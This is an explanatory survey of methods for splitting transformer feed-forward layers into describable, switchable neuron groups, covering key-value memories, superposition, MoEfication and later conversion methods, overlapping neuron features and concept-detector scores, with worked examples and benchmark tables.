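# Splitting transformer feed-forward layers into interpretable, switchable units

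## What a feed-forward layer computes and what it means to split it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Almost all of today's models are transformers, which stack many copies of a block with two layers, one of which is a feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each feed-forward layer runs thousands of small computations side by side and adds up the results, but none is labeled with its purpose. Researchers have tried to split these layers into smaller units that people can describe and can switch off, strengthen or delete. A good split would help explain how a model arrives at an answer, and might let someone remove one ability without retraining the rest.

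### The transformer block and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with perhaps a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through the blocks. In each block an attention layer moves information between token positions, for instance from a name to the pronoun that stands for it. The feed-forward layer (FFN, also called MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position on its own. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

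new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector at each position is thus a running total of the original token vector and every update so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it. After the last block, one more matrix turns the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because layers add their outputs to the total, any part of a feed-forward layer's output is itself an update, and one can run the model without that part to see what changes.

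### The layer as a sum over neurons

In its classic form, the feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them. The first matrix expands the input x, of width d, into a hidden vector that is typically four times as wide. The function σ acts on each hidden coordinate separately. It is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The second matrix brings the result back to width d. With that fourfold expansion, the two matrices hold 8d² parameters, compared with 4d² for the attention layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) use these counts in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* to put the feed-forward share at two-thirds.

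A neuron is one hidden coordinate together with its weights: a vector kᵢ from the first matrix, which reads from the input, and a vector vᵢ from the second, which the neuron writes out. Leaving out constant bias terms, the whole layer is

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each neuron compares the input with kᵢ, passes the result through σ to get its activation, and adds vᵢ, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream. No neuron's activation depends on any other neuron in the same layer.

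A feed-forward layer is easy to split exactly because its output is a sum of its neurons' contributions. One can sort the neurons into groups, compute a subtotal for each group and add the subtotals to get the same output. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, split T5, a Google language model, this way using MoEfication, a method that sorts a trained layer's neurons into groups. They still computed every group, so the regrouped model gave the same outputs as the original.

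But a random grouping would also reproduce the layer's output exactly. The number of ways to sort 4,096 neurons into 16 equal groups has nearly 4,900 digits, and every such grouping gives the same output, so an exact match doesn't show that a split is meaningful. The match is also guaranteed only when every group runs. Skipping a group changes the output unless all its neurons are at zero on that token.

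### The gated form

Most current models use a variant that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced into the transformer. It builds on the gated linear unit, or GLU, in which one reading of the input scales another:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ Swish(kᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and this version is called SwiGLU. GEGLU uses a different smooth function in place of Swish. The extra vector uᵢ adds a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the compared models the same size. After full training, the log-perplexity on unseen text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

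The gated layer is still a sum with one term per neuron, so the grouping argument still applies. But its neurons are harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, because uᵢ · x can have either sign. A description of what the neuron writes therefore has to cover both cases. Swish also almost never returns exactly zero, so calling a gated neuron inactive requires choosing a cutoff.

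### Neurons as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues interpret the sum over neurons as a kind of lookup table, in which each kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and each vᵢ is a value that the layer retrieves in proportion to the match. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text prefixes that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them.

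The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. One neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 13 fired on text that ended partway through a range of times, and one in the last layer fired on passages about television shows. Patterns of wording dominated the lower nine layers, and patterns of meaning dominated the upper seven.

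The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each vᵢ into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the layers above, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small fraction of neurons.

Two further measurements complicate the picture of a table with one entry per fact. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, so hundreds of values went into each sum. And in at least 68% of cases the layer's own top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it. Reading the neurons one at a time, even correctly, would not have told anyone what the layer was about to contribute. (The study also looked only at each neuron's strongest triggers, which leaves open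 what the neuron does the rest of the time.)

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates some interference between features can therefore store many more of them than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

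The smallest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" compresses five features into two dimensions. When all five features were present in every input, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength makes each of its two neighbours look about 31% active (the cosine of 72°) and gives the other two a negative reading. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the 31%. This filtering breaks down when several features appear at once, but if each appears independently in 10% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 8%. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with little interference, and language has many rare features.

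*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. A layer with exactly as many neurons as concepts could still have polysemantic neurons if the concept directions were not aligned with the neuron axes. Choosing new axes could fix this. In superposition, however, the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so no choice of axes can give each concept its own unit. Doing that takes more units than the layer has neurons, which is why transcoders replace the layer with a wider one in which few neurons fire at a time.

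The problem may be less severe in real models than researchers assumed for some years. σ acts on each coordinate separately, which puts some pressure on training to align features with the neuron axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to preserve the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other neuron was held at its average value. This matched the result for sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. The finding shows that few neurons matter for a given task, but not that each of those neurons has one meaning across all the other text the model handles. Checking that would involve many neurons, since even the small model Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 of them, according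 to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some models come with their feed-forward layers already split. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N smaller ones, the experts E₁ to E_N, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. In the basic version that Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, describe, the router multiplies the token's vector by a small learned matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer runs only the experts with the highest weights. Its output is

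y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, and zero for every expert that it did not pick.

Setting every gᵢ to 1 turns this into the grouped sum from before, with each expert as one group of neurons. With the router, most groups contribute nothing on a given token. The model is trained under that condition, so skipping the unpicked experts doesn't reduce its accuracy.

Engineers adopted the design for efficiency, since it lets a model have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call it the dominant choice for scaling language models. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%. The usual training objective rewards good predictions and, often, an even spread of work across the experts. It does not reward experts that a person could describe, so researchers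 have to measure whether a trained model's experts can be described.

### Three demands on a unit

A useful split has to meet three requirements. It should be *faithful*, so that the units together reproduce what the original layer computes. Researchers often check this by measuring how much next-token loss rises. Each unit should be *describable*, so that a short description predicts when the unit is active on text that wasn't used to write the description. The units should also give *control*, so that changing one changes the behaviour its description predicts and little else.

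A split can be faithful to the original layer, easy to describe, or useful for switching off a behavior without being all three. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first fires on both French text and legal text. Splitting the layer into its two neurons is faithful, but the first neuron has no single description, and switching it off to remove French would also damage the model's handling of contracts. A replacement trained to have one unit for French and one for law would be easy to describe, but it would only approximate the original layer, and some of its errors may matter. If a later layer also detects French, switching off even a perfect French unit may not visibly change the model's output.

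Real layers behave in much the same way. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the original neurons of one Gemma-2-2B layer with a transcoder trained to imitate it. The neurons make up the layer, so they reproduce it perfectly, but an annotator who saw the ten strongest triggers of each could make no sense of 36 out of 50. (Geva's students found patterns in all 160 of their neurons, but they saw more examples per neuron, and a pattern only had to appear in three of them.) For the transcoder, the number of unreadable units fell to 23 out of 50, though it captured only about 64% of the variance it was trained to reproduce. 66% of its units also had no close counterpart among the original neurons' output vectors. The transcoder may have separated concepts that the neurons mix, or learned units that the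 layer does not use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which, and the readability figures are rough because they come from one annotator and 50 units per method.

A good description doesn't guarantee predictable control over the model's output either. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and sorted 23 of the neurons involved into six clusters by their descriptions. Changing the strength of five of the clusters changed the model's top answer as their descriptions suggested. Changing the "state" cluster did not change the top answer, although its descriptions were equally sensible. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a clearer example in a model's activations, where a direction that separated real entities from invented ones without error was about 83° away from the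 direction that made the model refuse to answer.

Being able to control a model's behavior also doesn't guarantee a correct description of how the model works. If strengthening a direction reliably makes a model more polite, that identifies a way to control politeness, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues, but it takes further evidence to show that the model itself uses that direction to represent politeness.

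Control also needs two separate scores, one for whether an edit changes its target and one for whether it leaves everything else alone, because an edit that does nothing would get a perfect score on the second. In one test, Ye and colleagues tried to change a single attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan belongs to, without changing its other attributes. In the same Gemma layer, the other attributes survived about 95% of edits to the original neurons and 98% of edits to sparse autoencoder features, but the target attribute changed only about 1% of the time or less.

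## Sorting a trained layer's neurons into groups

One way to get units larger than a neuron is to sort a trained layer's neurons into groups. Any grouping reproduces the layer's output exactly when every group runs, so the important measure is how much the output changes when the model skips most groups. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured this on T5 and on BERT, an older Google language model. They turned each feed-forward layer into a mixture of experts built from its own neurons, and added a router to pick a few groups for each input.

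### Most neurons are at zero

The method depends on ReLU, the activation function in T5, producing exact zeros. Skipping a neuron whose activation would be zero does not change the layer's output, but it requires predicting the zero in advance.

Zhang and colleagues found that almost all neurons are at zero almost all the time. T5-Large has 700 million parameters and 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. After fine-tuning, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons, and the average was between 2.0% and 2.5%, depending on the task. Larger models were sparser. Before fine-tuning, the average fell from 4.2% in T5-Small to 1.5% in T5-XLarge. (Geva's Wikipedia model was much denser. A network with random weights activates about half of its neurons, so Zhang and colleagues guess that models like Geva's don't make full use of their parameters.)

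Skipping neurons one at a time would save little, because making a separate prediction for each neuron takes a lot of computation and chips work best on solid blocks of numbers. MoEfication therefore sorts the neurons into groups of 32, which gives 128 groups per layer in T5-Large, and decides whether to skip each group as a whole. Smaller groups would increase the router's computation, while larger ones would make the model compute more idle neurons along with the active ones.

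### Forming the groups

A good group contains neurons that fire on the same inputs, so the model can run or skip them together. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to find such groups.

Parameter clustering groups neurons using only the weights. It treats each neuron's key kᵢ as a point and applies balanced k-means, which sorts points into clusters of equal size around shared centres. Neurons with similar keys should respond to similar inputs.

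The other way uses the neurons' recorded activity. For every pair of neurons n and m, it computes

co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x), summed over the training inputs x on which both neurons fire

where hₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. These numbers define a graph in which each neuron is a node and each co-activation value is the weight of an edge. A standard partitioning algorithm then cuts the graph into equal parts while cutting as little edge weight as it can. It first merges strongly connected neurons into "super nodes", splits the smaller graph in two again and again, and finally swaps individual neurons across the boundaries where that improves the cut. In T5-Large's decoder, the half of the model that writes the answer, less than 0.1% of the edges crossed between groups.

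The neurons of a group usually sit scattered across the layer, so the last step is to reorder them. Write h for the row of all neuron readings, W₂ for the matrix whose rows are the values vᵢ, and P for the permutation matrix that puts each group's neurons side by side. Then

σ(h) W₂ = σ(h) P Pᵀ W₂ = σ(hP) Pᵀ W₂

The first step holds because P Pᵀ is the identity matrix, and the second because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. The reordered layer computes the same function as the original, but each group now occupies one contiguous block in each matrix.

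### A worked example

Take a layer with four ReLU neurons, two-dimensional inputs and outputs, and no bias terms.

| Neuron | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Parameter clustering gives the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The two keys within each group are about 1.4 apart, while keys from different groups are at least 2.8 apart.

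The input (1, −1) gives the readings 2, 2, −2 and −2. ReLU sets the last two to zero, so the output is 2·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (2, 2). The second group contributes nothing, so the model can skip it without error.

The input (1, 1) gives the readings 2, 0, 0 and 2, so neurons 1 and 4 fire, and the output is 2·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (4, 2). Now each group holds one of the firing neurons. The first group alone gives (2, 0) and the second alone gives (2, 2), so skipping either one causes an error.

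The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} would handle (1, 1) perfectly, but they would separate neurons 1 and 2, which must be together for (1, −1). Neuron 1 is active with neuron 4 on one input and with neuron 2 on the other, and a partition into pairs can keep it with only one of them. The co-activation graph gives more weight to pairs that are active together more often. If the training data contains (1, −1) three times as often as (1, 1), the edge between neurons 1 and 2 has weight 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 and the edge between 1 and 4 has weight 4. The lowest-weight cut into two pairs removes the weaker edge and keeps neuron 1 with neuron 2.

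### Choosing which groups to run

Once the neurons are grouped, the model needs a way to select a few groups for each input. Zhang and colleagues compared three main methods.

- The oracle computes every neuron's activation first, adds up the positive activations in each group, and keeps the groups with the highest totals. This saves hardly any time, but it indicates how well a given set of groups could do with near-perfect choices.
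- The similarity method averages the keys in each group and picks the groups whose average key points in the direction closest to the input's.
- The trained router is a small two-layer network that takes the layer's input and predicts the oracle's totals. Training one takes a few minutes per layer on a single GPU, using about 500,000 recorded inputs. On a sentiment task, the routers were about 80% accurate in T5-Large's encoder and about 70% in its decoder.

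Even the oracle doesn't always pick the best groups, because it ranks them by total activation, which measures how strongly the neurons fire but not what they add to the output. In the worked example, both groups have a total activation of 2 on the input (1, 1), so the oracle ranks them equally. But keeping the second group leaves an error of length 2, while keeping the first leaves an error of length 2.8. Finding the groups that best preserve the output would require searching far too many combinations.

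### T5-Large on a fifth of its neurons

Zhang and colleagues tested every combination on T5-Large with 20% of the neurons in each layer active. They used SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (reading-comprehension questions from school exams). The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Groups | Chosen by | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
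| Original model | (all neurons run) | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Co-activation | Oracle | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Co-activation | Similarity | 92.2 | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Similar keys | Oracle | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Similar keys | Trained router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Similar keys | Similarity | 86.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| Random | Oracle | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
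| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Random | Similarity | 90.3 | 75.9 | 56.7 |

With co-activation groups and a trained router, the model lost between 0.8 and 2.3 points. The average loss across ten datasets was about 1.5 points, and training the layers' second matrices a little further reduced it to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues concluded that transformers learn functional partitions. The title of their paper goes further, calling feed-forward layers mixtures of experts.

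The random groups weaken that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues made them by leaving the neurons in their original order, which has no known meaning, and cutting the list into blocks of 32. When the oracle chose among these blocks, the model scored within 0.3 points of the original on SST-2, 2.2 on MNLI and 1.3 on RACE. There is little reason to think that arbitrary blocks of neurons each have a function. A layer can therefore keep nearly all of its accuracy on a fifth of its neurons whether or not its groups mean anything, so preserved accuracy is weak evidence that they do.

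Sparse activation explains much of this. On SST-2, about 2.5% of T5-Large's neurons fire on an average input, or roughly 100 out of 4,096. If those 100 were spread at random across 128 groups, about 44% of the groups would contain none of them. The best fifth of the groups would hold more than half of them, and because the oracle selects groups by total activation, it would favour the neurons that fire hardest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice task is also an insensitive measure, since the layer's output can change substantially before the model's answer does.

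Grouping neurons by co-activation does make the right groups easier to predict. With a trained router, co-activation groups beat random ones by 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points. The gap was much wider with an even cruder method that picks one neuron at random from each group and uses its key to represent all 32. Co-activation groups then scored 85.3, 68.5 and 54.7, while random groups scored 65.9, 36.3 and 29.2, which is close to guessing on MNLI and RACE. One neuron's key clearly carries information about the rest of its co-activation group. But neurons can fire together without sharing a function that anyone could describe, so finding out whether these groups have one requires direct tests of what they do.

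### Groups in constant use and groups in rare use

The router used the groups very unevenly. Zhang and colleagues counted how often it picked each of the 64 groups in every encoder layer of T5-Small, again on SST-2 with 20% of the groups running. It chose some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%, whereas an even spread would have put every group at 20%.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled 10,000 inputs for each group in the last encoder layer and measured how similar those inputs were. The inputs of a rarely used group resembled each other much more than they resembled the inputs of other groups, but for the busiest groups there was almost no difference. They conclude that a layer has some general groups that help with most inputs and some specialised ones that may serve particular domains or tasks.

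The rarely used groups are the more promising candidates for describable units, although similarity among the inputs that activate a group is only a first hint. The often used groups are a problem for anyone who wants to switch individual abilities on and off, because a group that runs on four inputs out of five probably contributes to many abilities.

### Smooth and gated activations

MoEfication assumes that a neuron either fires or outputs exactly zero. But GELU, the smooth activation function in BERT and the GPT models, turns negative inputs into small negative activations. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the GELU in BERT-Large with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps. This lowered scores by 0.4 points on both SST-2 and MNLI. More than 80% of inputs then activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, although keeping 97% of the model's performance still required 30% to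 40% of them.

Gated layers are harder to split. It isn't obvious which of a neuron's two input vectors, kᵢ or uᵢ, to cluster. Activations can also be large and negative, so the sum of a group's positive activations no longer measures how much the group contributes. And because exact zeros are rare, skipping almost any group introduces some error. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) states that MoEfication does not transfer to language models with SwiGLU.

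Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues proposed an early fix in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023). They cluster gated neurons by their gate vectors kᵢ and train the router to predict the length of each group's output vector, which is meaningful for any activation function. The model then runs every group whose predicted length is at least a set fraction of the largest one, so the number of groups varies by token. When they applied the original MoEfication to Google's Gemma-2B, a gated model, its performance collapsed even after they switched it to ReLU. They attribute this to a few extremely large activations, which kept the router from learning to choose groups reliably.

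### Later conversion methods

More recent methods work on gated models directly. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pattern in Llama-2-7B much like the one in T5-Small. The paper counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation is among the 1,000 largest in the layer. Most neurons were active on only about 7% of tokens, but a smaller set was active on nearly all of them. A method that ignores this difference can scatter these frequently active neurons over many groups, which gives the router grounds to run almost every group.

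The method that later papers call CMoE puts the most often active neurons into a shared expert that always runs. It clusters the rest by the tokens on which they are active and picks the most typical neuron in each cluster as its representative. The router computes only these representatives and runs the clusters whose representatives score highest. The method needs no training, and eight text samples of 2,048 tokens each are enough to set it up.

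In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also use a shared expert but vary its size from layer to layer. They record each neuron's gate activation, the Swish(kᵢ · x) part of the formula, on examples from 42 tasks. Neurons whose activation varies a lot between tasks count as specialised, and the middle layers had more of these than the first and last layers. The router scores each group by comparing the input with the average of the group's gate vectors, much like MoEfication's similarity method.

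A side experiment in *ExpertWeaver* gives a sense of how much grouping neurons lowers benchmark scores. Zhao and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B with only half of its neurons, chosen individually for each token by the size of their gate activations. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2. When ExpertWeaver skipped just a quarter of the neurons, but in groups, the score fell to 60.4. Some of that gap comes from routing, because individual selection uses the true gate activations, while the router can only estimate which groups will matter. The rest suggests that the neurons a gated model needs for a given token don't fit neatly into a few fixed groups.

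DOT-MoE learns the groups instead of deriving them from a rule. Each neuron i has a trainable affinity A for each group e, and the method converts these affinities into a soft assignment:

M(i, e) = aᵢ · exp(A(i, e) / τ) · bₑ

M(i, e) is the share of neuron i that goes to group e. An iterative procedure sets the factors aᵢ and bₑ so that every neuron's shares add up to one and every group receives its exact quota, usually 128 neurons. This is an optimal-transport problem, in which fixed amounts move from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Lowering τ pushes the shares toward zero or one, and a rounding step then places each neuron in a single group. The original weights stay frozen while training adjusts the affinities and the router together, mainly to match the original model's next-token probabilities. Training therefore takes into account a neuron's value as well as its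 activation, whereas the oracle's totals in the worked example left out the value.

The choice of groups made a large difference in one layer of Llama-2-7B, where Bamba and colleagues compared several methods with 10 of 86 groups running. The mean squared error of the layer's output was 10.62 with random groups, 0.61 with CMoE and 0.29 with DOT-MoE. Random groups look much worse here than they did in T5, but the T5 results measured accuracy on a task rather than error in one layer's output.

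*Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) keeps the existing ways of forming groups but changes how many groups run. Earlier fixed-budget methods use the same number of groups in every layer. Spectral-MoE gives each token a total budget and learns how to divide it across the layers, adjusting the allocation as the token moves through the model.

The table shows one strong result for each method. The benchmarks vary between papers, so each converted model is comparable only with the original in its own row.

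| Method | Model | Neurons running | Original accuracy | Converted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMoE (Pei and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 75% | 68.9 | 63.4 |
| ExpertWeaver (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 75.2 | 67.0 |
| DOT-MoE (Bamba and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 80.6 | 72.3 |
| Spectral-MoE (Broveak and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 25% | 76.6 | 62.8 |

The CMoE figure includes a short round of fine-tuning. Similar fine-tuning, on 1.2 billion tokens, raised DOT-MoE's score from 72.3 to 73.4. With a quarter of the neurons running, Spectral-MoE scored 62.3 on Llama-3-8B and 63.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, where the original models scored 79.4 and 80.6. Spectral-MoE beat DOT-MoE's published results on both Llama models and tied on Qwen. None of these conversions comes as close to its original as MoEfied T5-Large did with a fifth of its neurons running, though the T5 tests used models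 fine-tuned for each task.

The aim of these later methods is speed. They try to make a model cheaper to run, and their main results are about accuracy and computing cost. The gains in running time can be modest: Pei and colleagues report a speedup of at most 1.17 times. (MoEfication, with a quarter of the neurons running, made T5-Large about twice as fast on an ordinary processor and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.)

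A group can help a model run faster without having a single meaning. One that mixed neurons for chemistry with neurons for football would work well as long as the router ran it for both subjects. Equal group sizes also suit the hardware, but there's no reason to expect every function in a model to need exactly 128 neurons. Bamba and colleagues illustrate specialisation with a two-dimensional map on which the outputs of different groups form separate clusters. This is weak evidence because each group's output is a combination of its own value vectors, so the outputs of random groups would probably separate too.

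### Letting the groups overlap

All of these methods assign each neuron to exactly one group. This is a problem for neuron 1 in the worked example, which fires with neuron 2 on one input and with neuron 4 on another. If many neurons are polysemantic, such conflicts should be common. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, avoid them by letting groups share neurons.

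They record a layer's activations on n tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ ZY, where no entry of Y is negative

Each of the k columns of Z describes one feature as a weighted group of neurons. Each column of Y lists how strongly each feature is present on one token. These strengths can't be negative, so the features on a token can only be added. Earlier work on images found that this tends to make a factorisation produce recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses. The standard technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, also requires A and Z to be non-negative. Activations in many language models can be negative, so Shafran and colleagues use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which requires only Y to be non-negative.

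In the worked example, A has the columns (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2). The features (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), each with strength 2 on its own input, reproduce both columns exactly, and neuron 1 belongs to both features. (Two features can always fit two inputs, so the exact fit is no achievement. In practice there are far more tokens than features, and ZY is only an approximation.)

To fit the matrices, the method alternates between two updates. With Y held fixed, it finds Z by least squares:

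Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With Z held fixed, it multiplies every entry of Y by a factor that improves the fit and is never negative, so Y stays non-negative. At each step it also keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each column of Z and sets the others to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, that leaves about 143 neurons in each feature. Multiplying these weights by the neurons' values vᵢ and adding up the results gives the vector that the feature writes to the residual stream.

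Shafran and colleagues used steering to test 100 features per layer in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model the opening words "I think that" and strengthened or reversed one feature while the model continued the text. For each feature, they generated 112 continuations at different strengths. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the feature's description and for how fluent they were, and the researchers used the best result for each feature. On 50 of the ratings, GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed well with human ones (rank correlation 0.8).

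The factorised features beat sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a method that computes a steering direction from sentences labelled by whether they show a concept. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency peaked at about 0.45 out of 2 and was only 0.10 in the first layer.

The comparison with autoencoders is also somewhat uneven. The factorised features came from 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, while the features from large public autoencoders were a random sample. Shafran and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on the same sentences, with the same number of features, but found training unstable on so little data. The result shows that groups of existing neurons can steer a model at least as well as these autoencoders did, but not how the methods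 compare when both have plenty of data.

The factorisation also shows how groups overlap. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day had some neurons of its own. Strengthening the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Strengthening only Thursday's own neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered most of the other days, but strengthening Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5. This overlap makes deletion harder, because removing every neuron in the Tuesday feature would also remove the core that the other six days depend on, while removing only Tuesday's own neurons might do little.

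Scale is the main open problem. Shafran and colleagues used at most 500 features per layer and left scaling to thousands for future work. Fitting requires storing a column of Y for every token used, which takes a lot of memory, so *DUNE* (2026) fitted the factorisation on only 400,000 tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the method as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small tests but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

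## Whether neuron groups correspond to functions

To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers use text labelled for a particular ability, such as telling two meanings of a word apart. They find the neurons whose activity tracks the labels and check whether those neurons belong to the same groups. They then damage the groups and see which abilities get worse.

### Scoring a neuron as a detector

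Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treated every neuron as a simple detector. They assembled 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and another 100 to 1,000 that don't. A neuron's response to a sentence is its highest activation on any token. A neuron is a good detector of a concept if ranking the sentences by its response puts those with the concept at the top.

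The score for such a list is average precision, or AP. At each sentence that contains the concept, one calculates the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it. AP is the average of these shares. Suppose three of six sentences are about football, and a neuron ranks them first, second and fourth. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the AP is about 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 when half the sentences contain the concept.

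Suau and colleagues call a high-scoring neuron an "expert unit", a term unrelated to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In RoBERTa-Large, the median concept had seven neurons with an AP of at least 0.95, out of 221,184 examined (a count that includes coordinates in the attention layers). Scores this high are very unlikely to occur by chance, even among so many neurons. But for most concepts, no sentence in the negative set contained the keyword, so a neuron that only detects the word would score as well as one that detects its meaning.

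The other 297 concepts are harder to detect, because both sets of sentences contain the same word in different senses. In GPT-2 Large, 15% of the ordinary concepts had a neuron with an AP of at least 0.997, while only 3.4% of the same-word concepts had one that reached even 0.985. Still, the top neurons partly reflected meaning. The top 1% of neurons for "chair" as a seat overlapped most with those for "table" and "bed", while those for "chair" as a professorship overlapped with those for "fellow" and "director".

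Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used the same score to compare whole sets of neurons in Pythia, a family of open models. They first checked in GPT-2 that the sets were stable, and found an overlap of about 0.8 (shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set) when they redrew the example sentences. They then correlated human similarity ratings for 1,000 word pairs with the overlap between the two words' neurons. The correlation was 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.79 in the largest, close to the 0.84 between human raters. With the same models' final-layer word embeddings, it was at most 0.25. The published version, *ExpertLens* (2026), adds that these neurons also match human ratings better than sparse autoencoder features do.

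The neuron sets also reflect categories. Of the neurons that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" all share, 42% also detect "animal". When Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced the four animals with random concepts, the share fell to 0.6%, and with four related concepts from another category, such as items of clothing, it was 8%. Across ten categories, the share ranged from 32% to 76% for concepts that belonged to the category and never exceeded 15% for mismatched concepts.

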